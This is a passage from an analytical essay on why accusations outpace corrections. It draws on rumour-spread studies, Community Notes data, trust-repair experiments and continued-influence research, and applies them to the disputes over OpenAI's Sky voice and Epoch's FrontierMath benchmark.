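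Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the reason. The false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. The study did not show that novelty causes sharing, but the idea is plausible. A story that a company stole a film star's voice is more surprising than one that it hired an actress through a casting call.

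The study included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. To check whether this selection affected the result, the researchers had three students judge 13,240 other cascades, and false stories again spread further. This is reassuring, but software had picked those cascades because they looked like rumours, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary news that nobody doubts.

Counting by cascade may also understate how far true stories travel. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, as happens when many people post the same news independently. Each cascade can be small even when the total audience is large. The study is therefore good evidence that a single false post tends to outrun a single true one, but much weaker evidence that falsehoods reach more people overall. In a note, Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study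 of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which the true ones got more shares per rumour, but they thought it too small and too early to be decisive.

False stories also seemed to spread through longer chains of people sharing with one another. But large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about, and the false cascades were larger. When Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape largely vanished. They concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily each person passes a story on.

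A later comparison, cited in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), found instead that posts volunteer fact-checkers labelled misleading got 37% fewer retweets than posts they judged not misleading. However, the volunteers chose which posts to assess, and a public label itself reduces sharing. How fast an accusation spreads is poor evidence of whether it's true.

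### How small differences in sharing add up

A slight difference in infectiousness can produce a huge difference in reach. Suppose an accusation and its correction each begin with 1,000 shares. These numbers are invented. Each share of the accusation leads to 1.2 more in the next round, on average, and each share of the correction leads to 0.9. After ten further rounds, the accusation's total is

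1,000 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2¹⁰) ≈ 32,000

and the correction's is

1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6,900.

The accusation is still growing in the tenth round, with about 6,200 new shares. The correction is down to about 350 new shares, and its total can never pass 10,000, however long people share it.

Starting late sets a correction back nearly as much. If each share of the correction led to 1.2 more, the same rate as for the accusation, but the correction came out five rounds later, it would have about 9,900 shares when the accusation had 32,000.

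Real claims don't spread at a steady rate, because people lose interest and the supply of new readers runs out. The number of shares is also only a rough measure of how many people read a claim. A newspaper can show a correction to a large audience at once, as The Washington Post did with the casting records, so the correction's reach depends less on readers sharing it.

### Whether accusations reach more people than corrections

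Shin, Jian and colleagues (2016), in *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election*, followed 57 rumours through 330,538 tweets and had students classify each distinct tweet as endorsing the rumour, rejecting it or unclear. For the false rumours with at least 200 tweets, an average of 3.4% of tweets rejected the rumour. The false claim that Mitt Romney's campaign slogan was the same as the Ku Klux Klan's drew 94,623 endorsing tweets and 535 rejecting ones, or about 177 to 1.

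Fact-checkers made little difference. The average share of tweets rejecting a rumour was 3.5% before a fact-checking site declared it false and 3.1% afterwards. Rejections did rise significantly for 12 of the 33 false rumours, but most tweets still endorsed them. MSNBC and The Washington Post apologised for repeating the slogan story without checking it. The apologies quietened the story for a while, but tweets endorsing it returned within a month.

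Of 782 tweets that cited a fact-checking site and were counted as rejecting a rumour, 557 only repeated the false claim, often because the site's headline had phrased it as a question. Readers had to follow the link to learn that it was false. The Washington Post avoided this problem in 2024 with a headline stating that OpenAI didn't copy Johansson's voice.

*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found a smaller imbalance in France's 2017 presidential election, where false stories averaged 27.3 shares on Twitter and articles debunking them averaged 7.1. The count may have missed many debunkings in newspapers other than *Le Monde*, so the true gap may be smaller.

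Corrections sometimes keep pace with false rumours. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) lists earlier counts of tweets about such rumours. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, there was one supporting tweet for every debunking tweet, while another rumour had 44 for each. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, a false warning about harmful chemicals in the rain spread less once people began tweeting corrections, according to *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017).

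The ratio varies too much to guess what it was for Sky or FrontierMath. Much of the evidence also comes from elections, where many people want a rumour about the other side to be true, whereas few people care that much about a mathematics benchmark.

### Whether the correction reaches the same people

For *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* (2022), Singh, Lima and colleagues surveyed about 18,400 people in June and July 2020 about 11 false claims concerning COVID-19. They asked whether people who saw a rumour also saw the correction, which counts of shares can't show. Some 84% of respondents had come across the most widespread claim, that existing drugs for malaria and HIV could help treat the disease, and 49% had seen an official source confirm or deny it. For nine of the 11 claims, no more than a quarter had seen a fact-check. On average, fewer than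 half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen the fact-check for it.

These figures depend on what people remembered, and the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements. The survey asked whether people had encountered the rumour in the last month, but it asked whether they had *ever* seen an official source address it, so it overstated the reach of fact-checks relative to the rumour. However, it didn't count corrections from friends.

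Fact-checks may also mainly reach people who already follow the news closely. *Trust the crowd* cites an analysis of more than 7 million Twitter/X users in the United States and India, which found that engagement with fact-checks came largely from the heaviest users. Users who followed partisan news outlets on any side were less likely to follow fact-checkers.

A correction is most likely to reach the people who saw an accusation if it appears in the same place. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch answered the complaint about FrontierMath directly under it on LessWrong. Anyone who heard about the complaint elsewhere had to rely on whoever retold it to mention his reply.

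People keep sharing false rumours even after someone corrects them in the comments. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) cites earlier research in which 51.9% of the reshares of false rumours came after a debunking comment.

### Crowd-written notes on X

X tries to get corrections to the right readers through a system called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Everyone who sees the post after that can also see the note, but someone who scrolled past the post earlier may never learn of it.

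Community notes clearly reduce sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. For each post with a public note, the researchers combined several posts without one into a composite whose views, likes and reposts had followed the same course until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect by comparing the post with its composite afterwards.

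On average, a note reduced a post's subsequent reposts by 46%, but its total reposts by only 12%. This implies that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared. Views fell less than reposts, by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall.

Slaughter and colleagues also split the posts into four groups by how quickly the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
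|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that attract a quick note may differ in other ways from those that don't, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Among the posts that got notes latest, the notes seem to have slightly increased views, perhaps by drawing attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

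Other researchers agree that notes work but come late. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) found that a note reduced retweets by almost half. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) put the average reduction at 62% across 237,677 cascades. Some of that difference comes from the dates they covered, since Chuai and colleagues' estimates for the months that Slaughter's team studied were 46% to 55%.

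The invented accusation from earlier shows why a few hours matter so much. If a note halved the accusation's rate from 1.2 to 0.6 after the second round, the accusation would finish the ten rounds with about 5,800 shares instead of 32,000. If the same note appeared after the eighth round, the accusation would finish with about 24,900.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that a Community Note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

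Community Notes take time to write, and raters take more time to agree on them. For misleading posts about health, the median time to a first note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). About 88% of those notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Individual users often respond sooner, however. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that over 99% of the misleading posts it examined had a fact-checking reply before anyone had created a note.

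*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed only 10% of them, and 30% of those later disappeared when their ratings changed.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to check. Only 3.3% had a public note. Many of the posts didn't need correcting, since Grok judged about half of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. But X can't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study.

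That rule puts a truthful company at a disadvantage. If people on X doubted OpenAI's statement that another actress had voiced Sky, volunteers couldn't have added a public note under the statement to say that records supported it. They could only have added notes to the posts accusing OpenAI, one at a time.

AI has made notes easier to write, but not easier to get rated. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that 14.1% of notes by AI systems reached the public, compared with 9.0% of notes by people. Only 1.8% of a newer kind, which Grok drafts and volunteers help revise, reached the public, and they took longer, though these notes mostly covered posts that had no others. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), volunteers and bots submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous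 six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings barely changed. The same claims also appeared on Bluesky, a rival network, where readers don't see notes posted on X.

### Why corrections start late

Making an accusation takes little work. A listener can remark within minutes that two voices sound alike, and anyone with an account can write a forum post. Answering an accusation requires documents, permission to publish them, or a new test. Journalists had to see records and interview participants to report on how OpenAI cast its Sky voice. Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to name it as FrontierMath's sponsor, and needed mathematicians to write new problems to test whether OpenAI's access to the existing ones had helped.

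Answering quickly has its own risk, as Epoch found when it had to correct its first statements about the held-out problems.

The delays in the two disputes varied enormously.

| Claim | When it became public | What answered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky was an imitation of Johansson | 20 May 2024, in her statement | The casting records | 2 days |
| OpenAI had secretly funded FrontierMath and had its problems | January 2025 | Epoch's confirmation | Days |
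| o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath | 20 December 2024 | Epoch's score of about 10% for the released o3 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath's answers | January 2025 | The first held-out results, for a later model | Many months |

The casting records came out in two days because they already existed and OpenAI wanted people to see them. That is quick for investigative reporting but slow for social media. A note citing the records on a post from 20 May would have fallen into the slowest group in Slaughter and colleagues' study, where notes prevented almost none of the sharing. But journalists were still mentioning Sky in 2026, so the records could have reached many later readers if more of those journalists had included them.

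No published study appears to have measured how far either accusation spread, or how many of the people who saw it also saw the reply. Research on rumours makes it likely that many didn't.

Companies can benefit from slow corrections too. For about four months, every published FrontierMath score for o3 came from OpenAI. Anyone who read the December announcement and then stopped following the subject would still think customers got a model that could solve a quarter of the problems.

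## Why a company's denial changes few minds

On the day Johansson complained, Altman denied that Sky imitated her. Soon after the accusation spread that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath, Nat McAleese denied it. Neither denial ended the argument. People who already suspected OpenAI had good reason to give a bare denial little weight, because they would have expected a guilty company to issue one too.

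Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be useful between people who want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take. But an accused company wants people to think it is innocent even if it is guilty.

In the earlier example, an ambiguous event left the more suspicious observer 77% sure of misconduct, which is odds of 10 to 3. Suppose that all innocent companies would deny the accusation, and that 95% of guilty ones would too. A denial then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.95:

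10/3 × 0.95 ≈ 3.17, or about 76%

The denial has lowered the observer's suspicion by one percentage point. Repeating it would do even less, since a company that has denied something once will nearly always deny it again. Now suppose the company publishes a record that is ten times as likely to exist if it is innocent:

3.17 × 1/10 ≈ 0.32, or about 24%

These numbers are invented. A real record's value as evidence depends on how easily a guilty company could produce the same one. If the observer suspects that the company picked one flattering document from many damaging ones, the record may be only twice as likely if the company is innocent as if it is guilty. The observer's belief in guilt would then fall only to about 61%.

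A denial is better evidence of innocence if a false one could be exposed. McAleese gave an order of events that a single download log could disprove. If only half of guilty companies would risk a statement like that, while 90% of innocent ones would make it, the statement would lower the observer's estimated probability of guilt from 77% to about 65%.

Companies have to issue denials even if hardly anyone believes them, because if every innocent company denies accusations, one that stays silent must be guilty. In practice, innocent companies sometimes stay silent too.

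### When silence suggests guilt

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller could prove its product's quality but doesn't. Suppose the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove its own quality for free. If buyers value every silent seller's product at the average of 50, sellers above 50 will show their proof. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to disclose theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

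One argument for suspecting an accused company is that an innocent company with proof would publish it, so a company that keeps its files private probably has something to hide. This holds only if proof is easy to provide, outsiders can tell that it is genuine, and they know the company has it.

Even a moderate cost of proving quality can keep many sellers silent. Suppose proof costs a seller 10 points. A seller with a quality of 20 then nets 10 by disclosing. Staying silent also earns 10, the average for sellers between 0 and 20, so everyone below 20 stays silent. If proof costs 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, and buyers can't tell a terrible product from a decent one.

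Real sellers often don't disclose, even though simple theory predicts that all but the worst will. Brendel, whose paper reviews the reasons, notes that both field and laboratory evidence contradicts this prediction. In 2000, for example, an American hospital association opposed a government plan to make hospitals report fatal errors.

For an AI company, the main drawback of disclosure is usually the harm it can cause rather than the expense. Publishing a file may expose an employee or contractor, break a contract or give a competitor a trade secret. Lawyers also tell clients to say little during a dispute, because the other side can use their statements in court. Sometimes an innocent company has no proof to publish. For example, no document could establish that nobody at OpenAI mentioned the film *Her* while choosing a voice.

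The unnamed Sky actress is a good example of silence with an innocent explanation. If she had spoken in public, listeners could have compared her voice with Sky's. That would have done OpenAI little harm, but strangers might have harassed her, and her agent cited her safety. OpenAI also declined to name any of its five voice actors. It gave this explanation only after the controversy had begun, so its post doesn't establish that the rule was older, but one would expect a company concerned about privacy to protect all five. A guilty company would have welcomed the same excuse. Showing the records and recordings to reporters was a reasonable compromise, since it gave outsiders some evidence without identifying her.

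Epoch's silence about FrontierMath is harder to excuse. Its contract explains why it didn't name OpenAI in public, but not why it didn't tell all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work. OpenAI had even less excuse, because it didn't give Epoch permission to name it before the November launch and has cited no privacy concern like the actress's to explain why.

However, Grossman and Milgrom's argument couldn't have helped readers in November 2024, because those readers didn't know there was a sponsor to ask about. Someone who replied to Besiroglu's apology suggested that people routinely ask Epoch whether it had undisclosed funders, and that Epoch answer yes, no or "can't reply". By giving the third answer, Epoch could comply with a secrecy clause while warning readers that one probably existed.

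### Experiments on apologies and denials

People don't necessarily respond to denials as the calculation suggests they should. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter, relying only on hearsay, told the applicant that people at her last firm had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules, and others heard her accused of understating a client's income on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

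In a pilot study with 71 other students, those who heard that the error was deliberate lowered their rating of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 out of 7 before she had answered the accusation.

The main experiment had 200 participants. In a second experiment, 444 others also read a state accountancy board's ruling that she was either guilty or innocent. The table gives their average ratings of her integrity.

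| Accusation | Ruling | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | None | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| She didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| She didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| She did it on purpose | None | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| She did it on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| She did it on purpose | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

When no ruling had settled whether the accused was guilty, an apology restored more trust than a denial after a charge of incompetence, but a denial worked better after a charge of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that one lapse counts much more against a person's honesty than against their competence. An apology for dishonesty therefore confirms the charge, and a promise to improve can't make up for that.

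Once the board had found her guilty, a denial was generally less effective than an apology. But if she had misreported the income on purpose, students thought equally badly of her integrity whether she had confessed or lied. They were less willing to hire her if she had lied, rating their willingness at 2.82 out of 7, compared with 4.07 after an apology. Kim and colleagues worried that such small penalties encourage guilty people to deny what they did.

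These results count against the view that denials are nearly worthless. Students who heard only a denial of deliberate misreporting rated the applicant's integrity at 4.39, far above the pilot group's 2.14. The comparison is rough because the pilot group consisted of different students, who rated her before she could reply. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, define trust repair as any rise above the level just after the offence, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. By these definitions, the denial repaired a good deal of trust, though not all of it.

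The applicant had advantages that OpenAI lacked. The people watching had never heard of her, she offered another explanation for the accusation, and the evidence against her was hearsay. OpenAI's critics already knew that its board had dismissed Altman over his candour. A denial may well persuade people who have no opinion of a company but do little to persuade those who distrust it.

*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) tested a company's denial instead of an individual's. In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. The evidence was weak in one version, while in the other a hidden camera had filmed an official taking a bribe from a Renergi executive. Renergi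 then either apologised or called the allegations groundless.

The researchers expected an apology to work better when there was film, but it did not. With film, students rated the company's integrity at 3.16 out of 7 after a denial and 2.43 after an apology. With weak evidence, the ratings were 3.59 and 2.44. Students were also more willing to rely on Renergi after a denial than after an apology, but this difference almost disappeared when the evidence was strong.

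Fuoli and colleagues suggested that the students hadn't found the film conclusive, and that Swedes may be unusually trusting. But even Renergi's best integrity rating was below the middle of the scale. The denial worked better than a confession of bribery, but no group saw the accusation without a reply, so the experiment can't show that the denial raised trust. It also measured only immediate reactions. Earlier experiments on corporate crises had mostly favoured apologies, but many of them concerned accidents such as plane crashes, which an airline can hardly deny and which people may blame on incompetence.

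*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found, in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, that silence was a poor response to accusations of either dishonesty or incompetence. Like an apology for dishonesty, silence fails to dispel the suspicion of guilt, and it offers no promise to do better.

In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025) adapted the job interview for 204 Swiss employees. An apology for incompetence again worked better than a denial, even after participants learned something good about the applicant. The study didn't test accusations of dishonesty, so it supports only the half of Kim and colleagues' result that concerns incompetence.

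### How OpenAI and Epoch responded

In the announcement that Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI said that it had "heard questions" about its voices and was "working to pause" Sky, but insisted that Sky was not an imitation. An innocent company might pause a voice as a small courtesy to an upset actress whose representatives were already talking to it, and a guilty one might do so to limit its legal exposure without admitting anything, so pausing Sky while denying the imitation reveals little about whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

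Altman also apologised, but only for not having communicated better with Johansson. Epoch AI also wrote that it had "not communicated clearly enough" about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. People who had merely handled things badly would say this, but it would also suit someone who had been dishonest, because it turns a question about integrity into one about competence. Kim and colleagues' results suggest why that would work. The tax return was equally wrong in every version of their film, but the applicant's best reply depended on whether people blamed ignorance or deceit.

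Epoch's apology deserves more credit than Altman's because it was more specific. Epoch named the people it should have told, explained what OpenAI owned and could see, and promised to tell future contributors about sponsorship and data access before they took part. A contributor to its next benchmark could check whether Epoch kept that promise. Altman didn't say what OpenAI should have told Johansson, or when.

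OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on FrontierMath. A small organisation might have overlooked the paperwork because both sides thought the point obvious, but a company that wanted to remain free to train on the benchmark would also have preferred not to sign. When Besiroglu mentioned the arrangement, one commenter told him to get it in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark replied that a signed agreement wouldn't be very reassuring either, because compliance would be hard to check and developers often train on test data without noticing.

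The mathematician was right about checking, but a signature would still have made a false promise more damaging if a former employee later exposed it. That would have made the promise more credible, though how much more would depend on how likely anyone was to find out.

Both organisations also released the facts gradually. OpenAI mentioned Altman's original offer only after Johansson had revealed it. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's "support" in December, its funding and access in January, and OpenAI's ownership of the problems a few days later. This can happen because an honest organisation under pressure publishes what it has confirmed and has permission to share, then adds the rest, or because a dishonest one admits only what has already come out.

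The successive disclosures differed in how much they added to what critics already knew. OpenAI's update supplied new dates, but most of them helped its case, and the awkward part was already public. Epoch volunteered that OpenAI owned the problems, which the original complaint hadn't mentioned and which made the arrangement look worse. That is some evidence of Epoch's good faith. Even so, every addition showed readers that the previous account had been incomplete and gave them a reason to wonder what else was missing.

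### How accusations change to survive

When evidence weakens an accusation, people often replace it with a similar one. For example, people who accused a company of cloning a woman's voice may instead accuse it of wanting a voice that sounded like hers. This shift is sometimes the correct response to the evidence, though it can look like bad faith.

Suppose someone is 77% sure that OpenAI did something wrong: they see a 40% chance that it cloned Johansson's voice and a 37% chance that it deliberately chose an actress who sounded like her. They give innocence the remaining 23%. Then reporters hear the other actress, whose natural voice sounds just like Sky. Suppose this evidence is twenty times less likely if OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice than under either of the other explanations. The 40 falls to 2, while the 37 and 23 stay the same. Dividing each number by the new total of 62 gives the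 revised probabilities.

| Explanation | Before the evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice | 40% | 3% |
| OpenAI chose an actress for the resemblance | 37% | 60% |
| OpenAI did neither | 23% | 37% |

This person should now be more confident that OpenAI wanted Johansson's sound, because one rival explanation has been nearly ruled out. But their total probability of wrongdoing should have fallen from 77% to 63%. Someone who drops the cloning theory and remains as sure of OpenAI's guilt has ignored part of the evidence. Hiring a soundalike is also a less serious charge than copying a person's recordings without permission.

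The claim that OpenAI wanted Johansson's sound is a fair refinement as long as something could count against it. Casting notes or messages that mentioned her would support it, while a complete set that discussed the finalists in detail without mentioning her or *Her* would weaken it. The evidence so far is much thinner, such as the agent's remark to The Washington Post that the name Sky was meant to suggest a cool, airy and pleasant sound. The accusation is unverified for now because outsiders can't see the messages, but it could still be tested. It would become untestable if its supporters treated the absence of such references as proof that OpenAI had deleted them, or decided that *Her* had influenced the casting team without their realising it.

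Some critics made a narrower charge about FrontierMath from the beginning, though the accusation appears to have retreated in the same way, from "they trained on the answers" to "they could have". Replying to Besiroglu's first statement, these critics worried that researchers would use the problems to compare versions of a model, even if they kept the problems out of the training data. An accusation can seem to change because different people made different versions of it, and the versions that are hardest to refute last longest.

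The claim that OpenAI used FrontierMath to guide its work is also testable in principle, because a log of when staff ran the benchmark would be evidence for or against it. One commenter argued that OpenAI had received the problems too late for them to guide the version of o3 it announced in December 2024. If the commenter had the dates right, that is a sensible point about o3, but it doesn't apply to models that OpenAI developed afterwards.

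The claim that OpenAI could have trained on the benchmark is different, because OpenAI can't deny it. The company had most of the problems and solutions, and no download log or test result will change that. The claim is a fair criticism of the arrangement even without evidence of misuse, since a benchmark's users shouldn't have to rely on one competitor's restraint. But it doesn't support an accusation against OpenAI, because it would be equally true if the company had never opened the files.

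## What people still believe after a correction

Some people still distrusted OpenAI after reading replies to the accusations against it, such as the Washington Post's report on the casting records. They may have misjudged the evidence or had other reasons for distrust. Psychologists study the first possibility as the continued influence effect, the tendency of a claim to keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction.

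### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiment on this is in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, as if reports were arriving one at a time. An early message said that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, which suggested that careless storage caused the fire. A later message said the closet had actually been empty.

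Participants then answered questions about the fire. Some tested their memory of the messages, while others required them to infer something, such as why the fire was so intense. Many people who knew that the closet had been empty still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Researchers measure the continued influence effect by comparing such answers with those of people who never read about the paint and gas.

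One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, describe how readers build a mental model of what caused what in an event. Without the paint and gas, the model has a fierce fire but no cause. People find this uncomfortable, and may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. In support of this, researchers have found that the effect can disappear if the correction offers another cause, such as arson.

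The other main explanation is about memory. A question about the fire may bring the paint and gas to mind automatically, whereas remembering that they weren't there takes some effort. If so, a person can know the correction and still fail to think of it when answering.

Both explanations could apply to Sky. Simply denying that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice leaves listeners wondering why Sky sounded like her. The casting records offered an explanation by showing that the voice belonged to another actress, who naturally sounded like Sky. But someone who hears Sky years later may still think of Johansson first, because the likeness reminds them of the accusation and not of the records.

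### How much of a false claim survives

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ on how well corrections work, from well to hardly at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

Suppose researchers ask three groups how likely it is that a company cloned an actor's voice. In this invented example, the average answer is 10% in the group that has heard nothing about it, 50% in the group that has heard the accusation, and 25% in the group that has heard both the accusation and a correction. The correction lowered belief by 25 points, which researchers call the correction effect. Belief is still 15 points higher than if nobody had made the accusation, which they call the persistence effect. Researchers could use the same data to report truthfully that the correction worked or that it failed to fully undo the accusation's effect.

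Researchers usually express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Others report a correlation, *r*, which for two groups of equal size converts to *d* by the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The table uses this to put four meta-analyses on the same scale. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured both effects. *How to Unring the Bell* (Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy, 2018) measured the effect of corrections, and *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) measured the influence that remains afterwards. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) covered only claims about science, and the table gives its later,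 corrected figures.

| Meta-analysis | Size | What corrections achieved | What remained of the false claim's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | 52 effects | d = 1.14 to 1.33 | d = 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy | Many kinds of claim | r = .35 (d ≈ 0.75), but r = .14 (d ≈ 0.28) for real-world claims | Not the main question |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | 32 studies | Not the main question | r = –.05 (d ≈ 0.10) |
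| Chan and Albarracín | 245 effects | d = 0.39 | d = 0.34 |

Walter and Murphy's result is compatible with Walter and Tukachinsky's, since a correction can greatly reduce a belief without eliminating it. The difference between Walter and Tukachinsky's result and that of Chan, Jones and colleagues is harder to explain. Both teams measured how much of the belief remained after a correction, and Chan, Jones and colleagues found at least seven times as much.

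The difference probably comes from the experiments they included. In those that Chan, Jones and colleagues pooled, the false claim had a very large initial effect (*d* = 2.41 to 3.08), so even a correction that removed about two-thirds of it would leave a large effect. Effects of that size are easy to produce with an invented story, because participants have no other information about it. But people who already have an opinion of OpenAI won't change it as much after hearing one accusation or one correction, which may be why Walter and Murphy found that corrections of real-world claims had less effect.

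Chan and Albarracín first reported that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, "not successful". To reach this conclusion, they counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then combined them. The result was a *d* of 0.19, or 0.11 after they fixed errors in their data, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the invented example, this method would average +25 and –15 to get +5, even though the correction removed more than half of the accusation's effect.

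In the blog post *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compared averaging correction effects with persistence effects to evaluating a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had failed. He also noticed that the combined figure was above zero largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects, so it depended partly on which type of effect researchers had happened to measure.

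Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and found that 18 of 52 later papers cited the result as evidence that corrections don't work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) put the number at six. They added that they had never said corrections had no effect. On their scale, zero means that a correction removed as much belief as it left.

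They combined the measures so that opposing publication biases would partly cancel out. Their data suggested that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the failures, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. This is a fair reason to combine the measures, but the combined figure is still not a good measure of whether corrections work. The separate figures are more informative, and they suggest that corrections of scientific claims remove very roughly half of the effect.

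Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which participants read an invented story, read its correction minutes later and answered questions immediately. Everyone in the corrected group saw the correction, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Someone who has followed OpenAI for years is in a very different position, so the laboratory figures are a poor guide to how many people still believe it cloned Johansson's voice.

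### Accusations against people

A retracted accusation against a person might be easier to discard than a retracted explanation for a fire, because a fire has to have a cause, while an opinion of a person can rest on many things. But an accusation can do harm even when nobody makes it outright. For *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates. The headlines were direct accusations of wrongdoing, questions about it, denials of it, or neutral statements. The questions hurt candidates nearly as much as the direct accusations, and even the denials left a somewhat worse impression than the neutral headlines.

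Becoming more suspicious after reading a denial isn't necessarily irrational. Newspapers rarely report that a politician has no ties to the Mafia unless somebody has alleged such ties, so the denial is weak evidence that an accusation exists. Some readers must have first heard of the dispute over Johansson's voice from the Washington Post's headline that OpenAI hadn't copied it.

In her 2016 paper "Belief Echoes," Emily Thorson gave that name to attitudes that remain after the false belief behind them is corrected. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, she told participants that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, then corrected the claim. Only participants who opposed the candidate's party still rated him lower than people who had never heard the claim did.

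Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that refuted accusations still lowered people's opinions of candidates, in a test that did not rely on party loyalty. In two experiments, about 950 Americans read mock social media posts about invented candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct in one post and cleared in a second, while others were never accused. Participants rated the cleared candidates about half a standard deviation lower than those never accused. After half an hour the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the second experiment it was no smaller two days later.

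Cohen and colleagues also tested the memory explanation. They looked only at candidates for whom a participant had correctly recognised which posts they had seen, including the refutation, and the effect on ratings remained. Forgetting the refutation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though many participants were excluded because they had too few such cases. Recognising a post in a memory test is also easier than recalling it unprompted while rating a candidate.

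Other researchers have found that people discard a retracted accusation almost completely. In an earlier experiment by Ullrich Ecker and Arnold Rodricks, participants read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then learned that he hadn't. Their final opinion of him was no worse than if they had never read the accusation. Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that such experiments made the accusation too easy to discard, because nothing else in the story supported it. They gave about 900 Americans 27 statements about a man called John. One statement described something bad he had done, and another supported it, such as a visit to the vet to treat his dog's head injury. Some participants then read a retraction of the bad statement. The table shows how far John's likeability fell compared with a group that never read anything bad about him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

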